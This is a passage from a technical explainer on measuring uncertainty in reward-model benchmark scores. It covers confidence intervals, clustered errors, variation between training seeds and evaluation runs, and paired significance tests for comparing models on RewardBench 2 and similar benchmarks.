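| Math | 183 | 70.0 | 3.4 | 25% |
| Safety | 450 | 95.8 | 0.9 | 2% |
| Focus | 495 | 95.4 | 0.9 | 2% |
| Ties | 102 | 83.2 | 3.7 | 30% |
| Average | 1,865 | 76.7 | 1.1 | |

The 95% interval for the average runs from about 74.5 to 78.9. Ten other models in the same ranking have scores inside that range. This does not show that the models are equally good, because they all answered the same items, and a direct comparison that uses this fact may still find a difference (see the section on testing whether two models differ).

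Precise Instruction Following, Math and Ties contain 24% of the items but account for about 88% of the variance in the average score. They have few items, and the model's scores there are further from 100% than in Safety and Focus. Doubling these three domains would take 445 new items and lower the standard error of the average from 1.12 to 0.84 points, while doubling the other three would take 1,420 and lower it only to 1.09. The small domains are therefore the best place to start extending the benchmark.

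A common shortcut is to put the average score and the total number of items into the ordinary formula. For this model, this gives 0.98 points, which is too small because the formula ignores the extra weight on items in the small domains.

The calculation approximates Ties as a plain accuracy. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) gives the Ties score as 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × margin, where the terms correspond to the two conditions described in the first section. A model can meet the margin condition on a prompt only if it also meets the accuracy condition, so each prompt contributes 0, 0.6 or 1. With an average of 83.2, the standard error for Ties lies between 2.0 and 3.7 points, depending on how many prompts earn partial credit. The standard error of the overall average lies between 0.99 and 1.12. Treating Ties as a plain accuracy gives the upper end of that range, so the approximation is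 conservative if the prompts are independent.

An evaluator who has the results for every item can use a bootstrap instead of the approximation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, resamples items within each dataset and then averages across datasets. For RewardBench 2, the evaluator would draw 475 Factuality items with replacement, 160 Precise Instruction Following items, and so on for the other domains, then calculate the six domain scores with the official rules and average them. Resampling from one pool of 1,865 items would be wrong because the benchmark fixes the domain sizes, and pooling would let them vary between resamples.

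### Several comparisons from one prompt

Each prompt in RewardBench 2, except in Ties, yields one right-or-wrong result. Each prompt in RM-Bench yields nine, one for each pairing of a right and a wrong version of the answer. *RM-Bench* (2024), the benchmark's original paper, arranges these results in a three-by-three grid for each domain. According to *Patterning in Practice*, the final score averages the four domains, with the two kinds of safety prompt pooled into one domain.

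The nine results are not independent. If a reward model fails to detect the factual error in a wrong answer, it will probably also fail when the same answer has more detail or formatting. The nine comparisons carry less information than comparisons from nine separate prompts would, so the ordinary formula underestimates the standard error.

The clustered standard error corrects for this. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts the overall accuracy p from each result (1 or 0), adds up the differences and squares the total. The standard error is then

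SE = (1/n) × √(sum of the squared totals over all prompts)

where n is the number of comparisons. If results within a prompt are unrelated, positive and negative differences partly cancel and the formula gives about the same answer as the ordinary one. If all nine results always agree, it gives the error for one result per prompt.

When every prompt has k comparisons, the correction multiplies the variance by the design effect:

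1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the average correlation between two results from the same prompt. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5, so the standard error is √5 ≈ 2.2 times the naive one. The nine comparisons from one prompt then give as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts and 11,943 comparisons. Suppose a model scores 70% in all four domains. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the standard error of its average is 0.49 points. If comparisons from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the standard error is 1.09 points, about the same as on RewardBench 2. On the chat domain alone, which has 129 prompts, the same correlation raises the standard error from 1.3 to 3.0 points.

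The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but Miller gives real figures for Anthropic's models on other tests. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. MGSM is probably the closest to RM-Bench because it also presents each problem in several versions. If RM-Bench had the same ρ as MGSM, its clustered error would be about 1.8 times the naive one.

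The correlation also depends on the model. A model easily swayed by style tends to get a prompt's Easy comparisons right and its Hard ones wrong. This makes the totals for different prompts more alike and lowers ρ, which can become negative. Evaluators should therefore calculate the clustered error from each model's own results. Within a domain, they can take the share of the nine comparisons that the model gets right on each prompt, then divide the standard deviation of these shares by the square root of the number of prompts.

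A bootstrap should likewise resample whole prompts, each with all nine of its comparisons. *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) tests models that interpret video from fixed cameras. For object tracking, it resamples 200 complete tracks rather than individual frames, because frames within a track are strongly correlated. Clustered normal intervals are unreliable when there are few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and his co-authors, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

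Clusters can be less obvious than in RM-Bench. The 16,038 votes in PPE come from 6,120 people, an average of 2.6 each, and one person's votes may be correlated because that person prefers short answers or has a favourite subject. If everyone had cast 2.6 votes and ρ were 0.1, the standard error would grow by about 8%. The real correction could be larger because some people probably voted much more often than others, and frequent voters add more to the variance.

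### Does a fixed benchmark need an error bar?

RewardBench 2 tests every model on the same 1,865 items, so one could argue that a score of 76.7 is exact and needs no error bar.

That objection is right if the claim is only about those items and their recorded labels. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The trade outlet Executive Gov summarises benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on a wider population of similar questions. The objection applies only to benchmark accuracy.

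Almost everyone who consults a leaderboard wants to know how a model would perform on similar prompts beyond those in the benchmark. A researcher who reports progress on instruction following, for example, does not mean progress on only the 160 prompts tested. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* argues for this reason that most evaluations must account for data noise, the variation in scores that comes from which prompts were sampled.

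A model's score can vary considerably with the choice of items. If Ai2 had randomly split the 160 Precise Instruction Following items into two equally valid benchmarks of 80, the difference between QRM-Gemma-2-27B's scores on them would have a standard deviation of nearly 8 points, even though the model and labels were unchanged. The full set of 160 is also just one of many sets that the same process could have produced.

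The objection is weaker still for benchmarks built on votes, because there the labels could have come out differently even on the same items.

A better objection is that benchmark items are rarely a random sample of anything. Miller's formulas rely on the assumption that they come from a hypothetical, infinite population of questions. PPE comes close to this, since Frick and his co-authors drew Chatbot Arena comparisons at random before cleaning them. Malik and her co-authors, by contrast, started with around 3,000 prompts, kept 1,865 after manual checks, and chose the mix of domains themselves. Their population is whatever the same procedure would produce if someone ran it again.

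A confidence interval for a RewardBench 2 score therefore shows how precisely the benchmark measures performance on similar items. It does not account for how much the score would change on a bank's customer questions or on answers from newer language models, and that change could be much larger than 2 points. The interval is also valid only if the items were not used to develop the model, for example to choose among checkpoints.

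Despite these limitations, a confidence interval is worth reporting, along with a statement of what it covers. If a score is uncertain by 2 points on items like those in the benchmark, it is at least that uncertain as an estimate of performance on other kinds of items.

### What leaderboards and papers report

Confidence intervals are not yet standard. The main RewardBench 2 table in Malik and colleagues' paper gives scores to a tenth of a point without standard errors, although the standard error is about one point. The MÖVE paper describes rankings without uncertainty estimates as typical of benchmark leaderboards. The exceptions Miller names are Meta's report on Llama 3 and Chatbot Arena, which publishes intervals for its ratings of language models.

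*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge answers for individual users, reports 95% Wilson intervals. Each accuracy comes from roughly 1,000 pairs, and the intervals extend about 3 points on either side. The paper concludes that its rankings are statistically robust. That may hold for models with widely separated scores, but the intervals are too wide to rank two models a point apart.

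Other papers report uncertainty, but not always the kind a reader needs. *Discretizing Reward Models* shows standard deviations without indicating which differences are significant. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also uses standard deviations as error bars for reWordBench, which tests reward models on altered versions of benchmark items. The paper treats gains of several standard deviations as a sign of significance. That inference depends on what varied between runs. If every run used the same items, the error bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of items.

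*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives bootstrap intervals for the quality of the language models trained with each reward model. The intervals come from resampling 100 test prompts, and Bowyer and his co-authors found undercoverage with samples that small.

Bhat and colleagues publish an interval for every model and task in VANTAGE-Bench and state that it covers only uncertainty from sampling items. The typical interval is ±1.0 points for a task with 3,276 items and ±7.5 points for one with 163, so a two-point lead can be meaningful on the first task but is weak evidence of a real difference on the second.

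Readers can often calculate a missing interval, since the ordinary formula needs only the score and the number of items. For a macro-average, they need the score and size of each subset. For a clustered standard error, they need the result of every comparison. Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses next to the score, along with the number of questions and, where it applies, the number of clusters. For QRM-Gemma-2-27B on RewardBench 2, that would be 76.7 (1.1), with 1,865 items in six domains.

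## Variation between training runs and between evaluation runs

The 95% interval for QRM-Gemma-2-27B on RewardBench 2, 74.5 to 78.9, applies to one set of weights. It doesn't measure how much the score would change if the developers retrained the model with a new random seed.

Variation between training runs doesn't matter to someone who only plans to download the checkpoint, but it does matter for claims about a training recipe. For example, in *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for image editing on the same 200,000 examples with different kinds of supporting text. Accuracy on the EditReward-Bench test set was 79.2% with preference labels alone, 84.0% with added explanations by GPT-5, and 85.1% when GPT-5 was given the original score before writing them. The last gain of 1.1 points could be due to chance if two runs of the same version would differ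 by about that much.

A leaderboard entry measures a checkpoint, but developers often want to reuse the training recipe. Malik and colleagues found in RLHF experiments that reward models with high benchmark scores often worked poorly when they were built on a different base model from the language model being trained. They therefore advise developers to train a new model with a top reward model's recipe rather than reuse its checkpoint, though the new model may score lower.

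### Why more test items cannot replace more seeds

Suppose a researcher trains s models with the same recipe and different seeds, and tests them all on the same n items. The recipe's mean score then has the variance

variance of the mean = T/s + A/n + E/(s × n)

T is the variance of the models' accuracies on an unlimited supply of items, so it reflects real differences in quality between seeds. A is the variance between items, since some items are harder for every model the recipe produces. E is the remaining variance, such as when one model happens to get an item right and another gets it wrong. T/s does not depend on the number of items, so a larger test set does not reduce it.

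Suppose a recipe has an average accuracy of 77.2%, and the true accuracies of its models have a standard deviation of 1 point. On 10% of the items, one of two models from the recipe is right and the other is wrong. E is half that share, 0.05. T, A and E add up to 0.772 × 0.228, so A is about 0.126. The table gives the standard error of the recipe's mean score in points.

| | 1,000 items | 10,000 items | Unlimited items |
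|---|---|---|---|
| One seed | 1.66 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Five seeds | 1.25 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

With one seed, no number of items can bring the standard error below 1 point.

The spread of scores on a real test set slightly overstates T, because some of it is due to chance on those particular items. If two models differ in this way on a share D of the n items, chance adds D/(2n) to the variance of each score. With 1,000 items, the seeds in the example would show a standard deviation of about 1.2 points instead of 1.

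### What changes between training runs

Developers build most reward models by replacing a language model's output layer with a scoring head, a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into one number. The head has no earlier training, so it starts with random weights. The random seed usually determines these weights and the order of the training pairs.

The choice of checkpoint can add more variation. In one set of runs by Malik and colleagues, models with the same base, data and learning rate scored 60.0 after one epoch (a full pass through the data), 63.5 after two and 61.9 after three. A stopping rule that developers set in advance is part of the training recipe, but picking the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the result, just as reporting the best seed does.

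Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, come close to isolating the effect of the scoring head. Their work follows ensemble studies from 2023 and 2024, which combined several reward models to keep a language model from exploiting the errors of any one. They partly trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B, added nine more heads, froze the rest of the model and trained all ten heads on the same preference data. For the chosen answers in the original RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores ranged from about 3 to 14, a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 to 3.7. The gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers also varied across heads, so the heads differed by more than a constant.

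These figures don't measure how much accuracy varies, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. A gap that shrinks from 6 to 3 leaves the same response ahead, and a head that doubles every score changes the gaps but not which response scores higher. Because the rest of the model was frozen, the figures also leave out the variation that full retraining would add.

### How far apart retrained models score

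In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models but do not report the spread between seeds. Their table of RLHF experiments still allows a rough estimate of the spread in accuracy, because it contains two pairs of reward models with identical listed settings. One pair, based on Tulu 8B, scored 60.0 and 59.1 on RewardBench 2, and the other, based on Llama 8B, scored 72.9 and 71.9. If only the seed differs within each pair, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.7 points.

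With only two pairs, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from about 0.35 to 4.2 points. The models in each pair may also differ in more than the seed, because the list of settings is incomplete. Another Tulu model with the same listed settings as the first pair scored 6.1 because the team had deliberately trained it on reversed labels.

If 0.7 is about right, the difference between two single runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of about 1 point. In three of the paper's comparisons, a second epoch raised the score by 3.5, 1.1 and 0.3 points. Only the first gain is clearly larger than a change of seed would produce.

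Neither Malik and colleagues nor Banerjee and colleagues directly measure how much accuracy varies between retrained reward models, so evidence from other language models is useful, though indirect. *CaveBench* (2026), which introduces a test of physical reasoning, reports scores for a language model trained on preference data with two methods and two seeds each. With KTO, the two models scored 47.8% and 50.3%. With SimPO, both scored 57.2% overall, but 57.0% and 55.0% on the 200 questions that involve four events. A macro-average can hide seed variance in the same way, so the spread for each domain is worth reporting too.

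Two seeds give only a crude estimate. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used a better design, comparing ten language models that differed only in their pretraining seed. It reports both the standard deviation across seeds and bootstrap intervals for the test items. Applying this design to a reward model would take a lot of compute but is feasible. Malik and colleagues needed 64 GPU hours per epoch to train an 8B model, so ten seeds would need 640 GPU hours per epoch. Evaluating one model takes about eight minutes.

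### The same weights with different batch sizes

An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score every time only if the rest of the set-up stays the same. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an Interconnects blog post by one of the benchmark's developers, describes a user who ran the RewardBench software to test beaver-7b-v1.0-cost on 985 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. The model matched 42.9% of the labels with a batch size of 1, 47.6% with 2 and 48.0% with 3. The lowest and highest results differed by about 50 pairs, although the weights and data were the same.

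The batch size is the number of texts the hardware processes together. Texts differ in length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. It reads the score at the end of each real text, so it has to find where that text ends. For one model, Interconnects found that the software cut off long texts without restoring the token that marks the end, so it could read the score in the wrong place.

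Some models also ran on code that did not support batches but gave no warning. One of these models scored five copies of the same text in a single batch, and the scores ranged from −2.74 to −1.98. A model that worked correctly gave all five copies a score of −1.11.

The developers stopped the software from cutting off texts and put the padding before the text instead of after it. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the batch sizes tested, which ranged from 1 to 20. The chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the answer.

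| Model and set-up | Lowest | Highest | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, wrong chat template, before the changes | 43.1% | 47.7% | 4.6 |
| Beaver, wrong chat template, after the changes | 46.5% | 47.9% | 1.4 |
| Beaver, correct chat template, after the changes | 45.2% | 46.1% | 0.9 |
| OpenAssistant 1.4B, after the changes | 59.0% | 60.0% | 1.0 |
| A stronger model, after the changes | 76.4% | 77.6% | 1.1 |

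Using the wrong chat template changed the Beaver model's accuracy by up to 1.9 points at the same batch size. Much of the remaining variation probably comes from rounding. Reward models often run with 16-bit numbers, and a different batch size can change the order of the calculations and therefore the rounding errors. Interconnects found that 32-bit numbers reduce this variation but do not eliminate it, and describes an error of 1–3% as unavoidable for most accuracy scores.

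The accuracies of the stronger model and the Beaver model varied by similar amounts after the changes, even though their average gaps between chosen and rejected answers were 2.6 and about −0.2, respectively. These results give little support to the post's further suggestion that models with a wide average gap should be less sensitive to this noise.

Repeating the evaluation with the same settings will usually give the same result, so it will not average out this kind of error. Evaluators should instead keep the batch size, numerical precision, chat template and software versions fixed for all models, and publish them with the scores. A quick way to test whether batching changes the scores is to score a few answers alone and then in a batch with longer ones. Evaluators should also check the number of items in the results, since one common tool for running models on several GPUs can add or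 drop some.

### Repeated runs of language model judges

A judge's score varies less between runs when its verdicts are more consistent. If a judge has an 80% chance of picking the right answer on each of 1,000 items, its score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and averaging three runs reduces this to 0.7. If the judge is instead always right on the same 800 items and always wrong on the other 200, its score won't vary. Only repeated runs can show where a real judge falls between these cases.

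A judge may also favour whichever answer comes first or last. Evaluators can show the answers in several orders and average the results. In RewardBench 2, judges either pick the best of four answers or rate each one separately from 1 to 10. Separate ratings avoid the order problem but often produce ties, which earn partial credit. Malik and colleagues report each judge's better score from the two formats, which gives judges a small advantage over reward models with only one set-up.

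Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests. Accuracy varied by up to 15 points on a test with 30 questions and by up to 13 on one with 40. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the standard deviation cannot exceed 9.1 points with 30 independent questions, so the largest figures are probably ranges. One model's accuracy also varied by up to 8% between computer clusters. They recommend at least ten runs, which makes sense for such small tests but may be more than necessary for evaluating a judge on a benchmark with thousands of items.

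Larger models' scores can vary less between evaluation runs. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), repeated evaluations of the same checkpoints had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.3 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and 4.2 to 5.6 points for a model with 4 billion parameters. The paper warns that these figures do not estimate variation between training seeds.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

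Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether training or the choice of test items causes more uncertainty. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that training mattered more. They trained a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a fixed 1,000-item test, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They put the sampling error at ±3.4 points and call training variance "roughly twice as large".

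That comparison seems to be between spreads, not variances. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error from the choice of items is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation between seeds is then 2.5 times as large, and the variance is more than six times as large.

Bhat and colleagues, who built the video benchmark VANTAGE-Bench, call item sampling the dominant source of uncertainty. They ran one model three times with different evaluation seeds, and its scores on five tasks had standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.42 points. The 95% intervals from item sampling extended 2.3 to 7.6 points on either side. However, all three runs used the same weights and always chose the most likely next word, so the scores had little room to vary between runs.

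The two findings are compatible. Bhat and colleagues show that item sampling matters more than evaluation randomness for a fixed checkpoint under those settings. Their runs don't show how retraining the model would change the results, which is what Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured.

The standard deviation of 4.4 points may be a poor guide to reward models, though. With only three runs, its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, and one bad run accounts for most of the spread. The model from that run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. A reward model that only outputs a number cannot fail this way. If the test's three parts count equally, the bad run's lower logic score alone accounts for about 6.5 of the 7.6 points between it and the average of the others.

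Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculate how many seeds a comparison of two recipes needs. For a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, the number per recipe is about

2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. At σ = 4.4, detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40 seeds per recipe. With the rough estimate of 0.7 from RewardBench 2, detecting a 1-point difference would take about 11, or around 1,400 GPU hours for two 8B recipes trained for one epoch. The formula leaves out sampling error from the items, and it is too optimistic when the answer is only a few seeds.

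Replication across different set-ups can also provide evidence. Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept only one accuracy effect, a 6.9-point difference between training recipes estimated from 15 separately trained models.

### Reporting the best run

If scores are normally distributed across seeds, reporting only the best of several runs overstates the recipe's average by an expected amount that depends only on the number of runs and the standard deviation between seeds.

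| Runs | Expected inflation (standard deviations) | Inflation if the standard deviation is 0.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.4 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.1 points |

Malik and colleagues' list of top models for each combination of base model and training data has this problem. Part of a top model's advantage may be real, because a better learning rate should help in every run. The part that comes from the seed is inflation, which grows with the number of attempts. The team ran most of its initial experiments on Tulu 8B SFT and trained only five 70B models, so the Tulu 8B SFT models had more chances of a lucky score. The scores of two equally good recipes would differ by about 1.1 points on average if one was the best of ten runs and the other came from a single run.

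The best run is often a better model than the average one, so its score is less misleading for someone who downloads it than for someone who repeats the recipe. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, the best of five seeds would score about 1.4 points above the recipe's average. About 0.9 points would come from the checkpoint being better, and 0.5 from luck on those items. Someone who repeats the recipe once should expect a score about 1.4 points lower. The same kind of luck inflates the top score in a leaderboard with many models (see the section on uncertainty in a ranking).

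Researchers making a claim about a training recipe should report the number of runs and the mean and standard deviation over all seeds, including failed runs. If they plan to release only the best model, they can choose it using separate validation items and then test it once on the benchmark. The benchmark score is then a fair estimate for that checkpoint, but it will still tend to be higher than the recipe's average.

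## Testing whether two reward models differ

Two scores can have overlapping confidence intervals and still differ by more than chance would explain. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using GPT-5.4 as a judge on the same 300 Factuality items from RewardBench 2. In the first, the judge saw the four answers once, in a fixed order. In the second, it saw them in seven different orders, and a formula combined its ratings. Accuracy was 86.0% (95% interval 82.1 to 89.9) with the first method and 91.3% (88.1 to 94.5) with the second, so the intervals overlap. But there were only 26 items that one method got right and the other got wrong, and the second method was right on 21 of them. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 400 experiments.

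### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Requiring that the two models' confidence intervals not overlap is too strict, even when the models answer different items. In that case, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is smaller than SE_A + SE_B because two independent scores are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions.

The rule is even stricter when both models answer the same items. An unusually hard set of items lowers both scores, so its effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The evaluator has to compare the models item by item to take advantage of this.

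Suppose models A and B both score the same 2,000 preference pairs.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,350 | 130 |
| A wrong | 110 | 410 |

A's accuracy is 74.0% and B's is 73.0%. The 1,350 items that both get right and the 410 that both get wrong add nothing to the gap. It comes entirely from the 240 discordant items, the ones that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. With b items that only A gets right and c that only B gets right,

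gap = (b − c) / n

SE of the gap = (1/n) × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)

The gap is 20/2,000, or 1.0 point, and its standard error is 0.77 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5. Without pairing, the standard error would be 1.4 points. For these two models, the smallest gap that counts as a difference depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Smallest gap (points) |
|---|---|
| The two 95% intervals do not overlap | 3.9 |
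| Unpaired test at the 5% level | 2.7 |
| Paired test at the 5% level | 1.5 |

A paired test requires more than the two scores. If A alone had been right on 30 items and B alone on 10, the scores would still be 74.0% and 73.0%, with the same intervals, but p would be about 0.002 instead of 0.2.

A reader without item-level results can still calculate the paired error if the paper reports the correlation r between the two models' results (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Miller gives the formula:

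SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

In the example, the correlation r is 0.69. When r is unknown, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* offers a rule of thumb, based on many model pairs, that the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one score. This is equivalent to assuming r is 0.5 for two models with similar accuracy. The rule is based on benchmarks that score language models' own answers, so it may be less accurate for reward models.

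### McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap

McNemar's test treats each discordant item as a coin toss. If the models are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the one that is right. The test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For counts of 130 and 110, the statistic is 400/240 = 1.67, which gives p = 0.20. If the models were equally accurate, about one comparison in five would show a gap at least this large.

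The test has several versions. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, subtracts 1 from |b − c| before squaring, to correct for counts being whole numbers. This continuity correction raises p to 0.22 in the example. The exact version, which calculates the coin-toss probability directly, also gives 0.22.

The choice matters most when there are few discordant items. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which compares models that control robots, uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25. Huang and colleagues' second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 24 discordant items, improving on 17 and getting worse on 7. The exact p was 0.064, while the simple formula would have given 0.041, below the usual 0.05 threshold.

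Even with a large sample, the simple and exact versions of the test can fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two language models 0.46 points apart on a benchmark with 10,042 items, where the simple version gives p = 0.049 and the exact one gives p = 0.054. In the paper's simulations with 500 items, both versions had false-positive rates close to the intended 5%. When the simple version detected a real difference 79% of the time, the exact one did so 76% of the time. Either version is reasonable if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the results.

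The paired bootstrap also works for scores that are not just right or wrong, such as the partial credit in Ties. It resamples items as the bootstrap for one model's score does, but keeps both models' results for each item together and recalculates the gap between the models each time. The gap is significant if the 95% interval excludes zero. Resampling each model's results separately would lose the pairing and produce the larger, unpaired error.

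*RewardExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain reward models' preferences, combines this test with repeated training. It resamples the same 300 pairs of responses for each of three training seeds. On one metric, the gain over GPT-4o was between 0.233 and 0.258, and all three intervals excluded zero. Testing three seeds supports a claim about the training method better than testing one checkpoint would.

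### Clusters and macro-averages

The formulas above assume that items are independent. For RM-Bench, which has nine comparisons per prompt, the evaluator can adapt the clustered formula given earlier for one model's score. The evaluator replaces each right-or-wrong result with 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise, and replaces the overall accuracy with the overall gap. A bootstrap should again resample whole prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the equivalent with paraphrases, keeping all versions of a question together.

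Kotawala shows how much clustering can change the number of questions needed to compare two models. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, two neighbouring models in the top ten were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap reliably. But the gap came mostly from some of the benchmark's 14 subjects, and when he treated subjects as clusters, the number needed rose to 13,621, more than the 12,032 questions in the benchmark.

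That correction is appropriate if the claim covers subjects outside the benchmark, but too severe if it covers only those 14 subjects. RewardBench 2 doesn't need it for its six domains, because a new version built the same way would have the same six, but it does need a macro-averaged error. The evaluator calculates the paired standard error within each domain, then combines the six as for one model's average. A bootstrap again resamples items within each domain, but records the difference between the two models' averages.

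Pooling all 1,865 items in a single McNemar test would be a mistake, because it would test the difference in accuracy across all items rather than the difference in macro-average, which determines the ranking. In the results Malik and colleagues published, Gemini 2.5 Flash leads QRM-Gemma-2-27B by 0.5 points on the macro-average. If every item counted equally, QRM would lead by about 4 points, 83.0% to 78.9%, because it does better in the three largest domains. The pooled test would probably find a significant difference in favour of the lower-ranked model.

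### Relabelling only the discordant items

If both models pick the same answer on an item, a wrong label changes their scores equally and doesn't change the gap between them. Label noise can therefore affect the comparison only through items on which the models pick different answers.

In the example, this means the evaluator needs new votes on 240 items instead of 2,000. In the audit by Land and Bikel, every generative model gave the same answer on 8% of the items, so better labels for those items would not change any comparison among those models.

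Suppose each label in the example is a single vote and that 84% of people prefer the more popular answer on every item. We would then expect the 130 to 110 split if A had picked the popular answer on about 135 of the discordant items and B on about 105. With enough votes to identify the popular answer on each item, the gap would rise from 1.0 to 1.5 points and p would fall from 0.20 to about 0.05. There would still be 240 discordant items, because the models' choices do not change, but label noise would no longer reduce the measured gap. The benefit could be larger in practice, because models probably disagree more often on items that divide people.

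The precautions for reviewing flagged labels apply here too. If annotators call two answers equal, the item counts for neither model. With two answers per item, the models' choices alone determine which items need new votes, so the new votes can be added to the old one without biasing the comparison. RewardBench 2 has four answers per item, so two models can both be wrong while picking different answers, and a corrected label might favour one of them. The evaluator should therefore relabel every item on which the models' choices differ, including those both models currently get wrong.

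Relabelling only these items supports a comparison of A and B, but not an estimate of either model's accuracy. Exactly one model is right on each discordant pair, so any new label that raises one score lowers the other by the same amount. In the example, A would rise to 74.25% and B would fall to 72.75%, leaving their average at 73.5%. But if 84% of people prefer the popular answer on every item, the two models pick that answer about 85% of the time on average. Both scores remain too low because the other 1,760 items keep their old single votes.

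The partly corrected labels are also unsuitable for evaluating a third model. Model C will disagree with A on some items where A and B agreed, and those items still have their old labels.

### How many items a comparison needs

Let D be the share of discordant items and δ the gap that the evaluator wants to detect. For a test at the 5% level that finds a real gap of that size 80% of the time (80% power), the required number of independent items is

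n = 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

| Discordant items | 0.5-point gap | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 970 | 430 |
| 12% | 37,700 | 9,400 | 2,300 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 62,800 | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,700 |

The gap in the formula is measured against the recorded labels. With 12% discordant items, detecting an expected leaderboard gap of 1 point requires about 9,400 pairs. If the models differ by 1 point in how often they pick the popular answer, but noisy labels shrink the measured gap to 0.68 points, detecting it requires about 20,000 pairs.

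Extra votes on discordant pairs can replace much of that increase. If 84% of people prefer the popular answer, adding four votes to each discordant pair means the majority of five picks that answer about 97% of the time. The expected gap is then 0.94 points, and about 10,700 pairs are enough. About 1,300 of those would be discordant, and adding votes to them is probably cheaper than collecting more than 9,000 new prompts with answers and labels.

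If the benchmark already exists, the formula can be turned around to give the smallest detectable gap:

δ ≈ 2.80 × SE of the gap

For the 2,000 pairs in the example, that is 2.2 points. An observed gap of 1.5 points would be just significant, but if the true gap were 1.5 points, about half of such test sets would not show a significant difference.

Standard sample-size calculators can give the wrong answer when two models are compared on the same items. Kotawala tried five formulas and tools on two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, a comparison that needs 1,028 items. Three of them return 736 items per group, assuming independent groups. A user who multiplies this by 1 − 0.3 to allow for pairing gets 515, about half the number needed. The mistake comes from using the variance of one model's result as the variance of the difference between two.

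He also finds that paired comparisons typically need less than half as many items as unpaired ones. Across 40 comparisons on the Open LLM Leaderboard, pairing reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15. He attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is paired. Miller's formula also covers language model judges whose verdicts vary between runs, where repeated verdicts can replace some items. In Miller's example with 198 questions, averaging ten runs instead of using one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

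Evaluators should decide the number of items before they start. Testing after every new batch and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. Some methods allow continuous checking, but in Kotawala's MMLU-Pro comparison they roughly doubled the required sample.

### The top of RewardBench 2

When Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025, the top four models were Gemini 2.5 Flash (77.2), QRM-Gemma-2-27B (76.7), INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (76.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5). Each score is an average with a standard error of about 1.1 points. The smallest significant gap between two models shrinks as their results within each domain become more correlated, from about 2.6 points at a correlation of 0.3 to 2.2 at 0.5 and 1.7 at 0.7.

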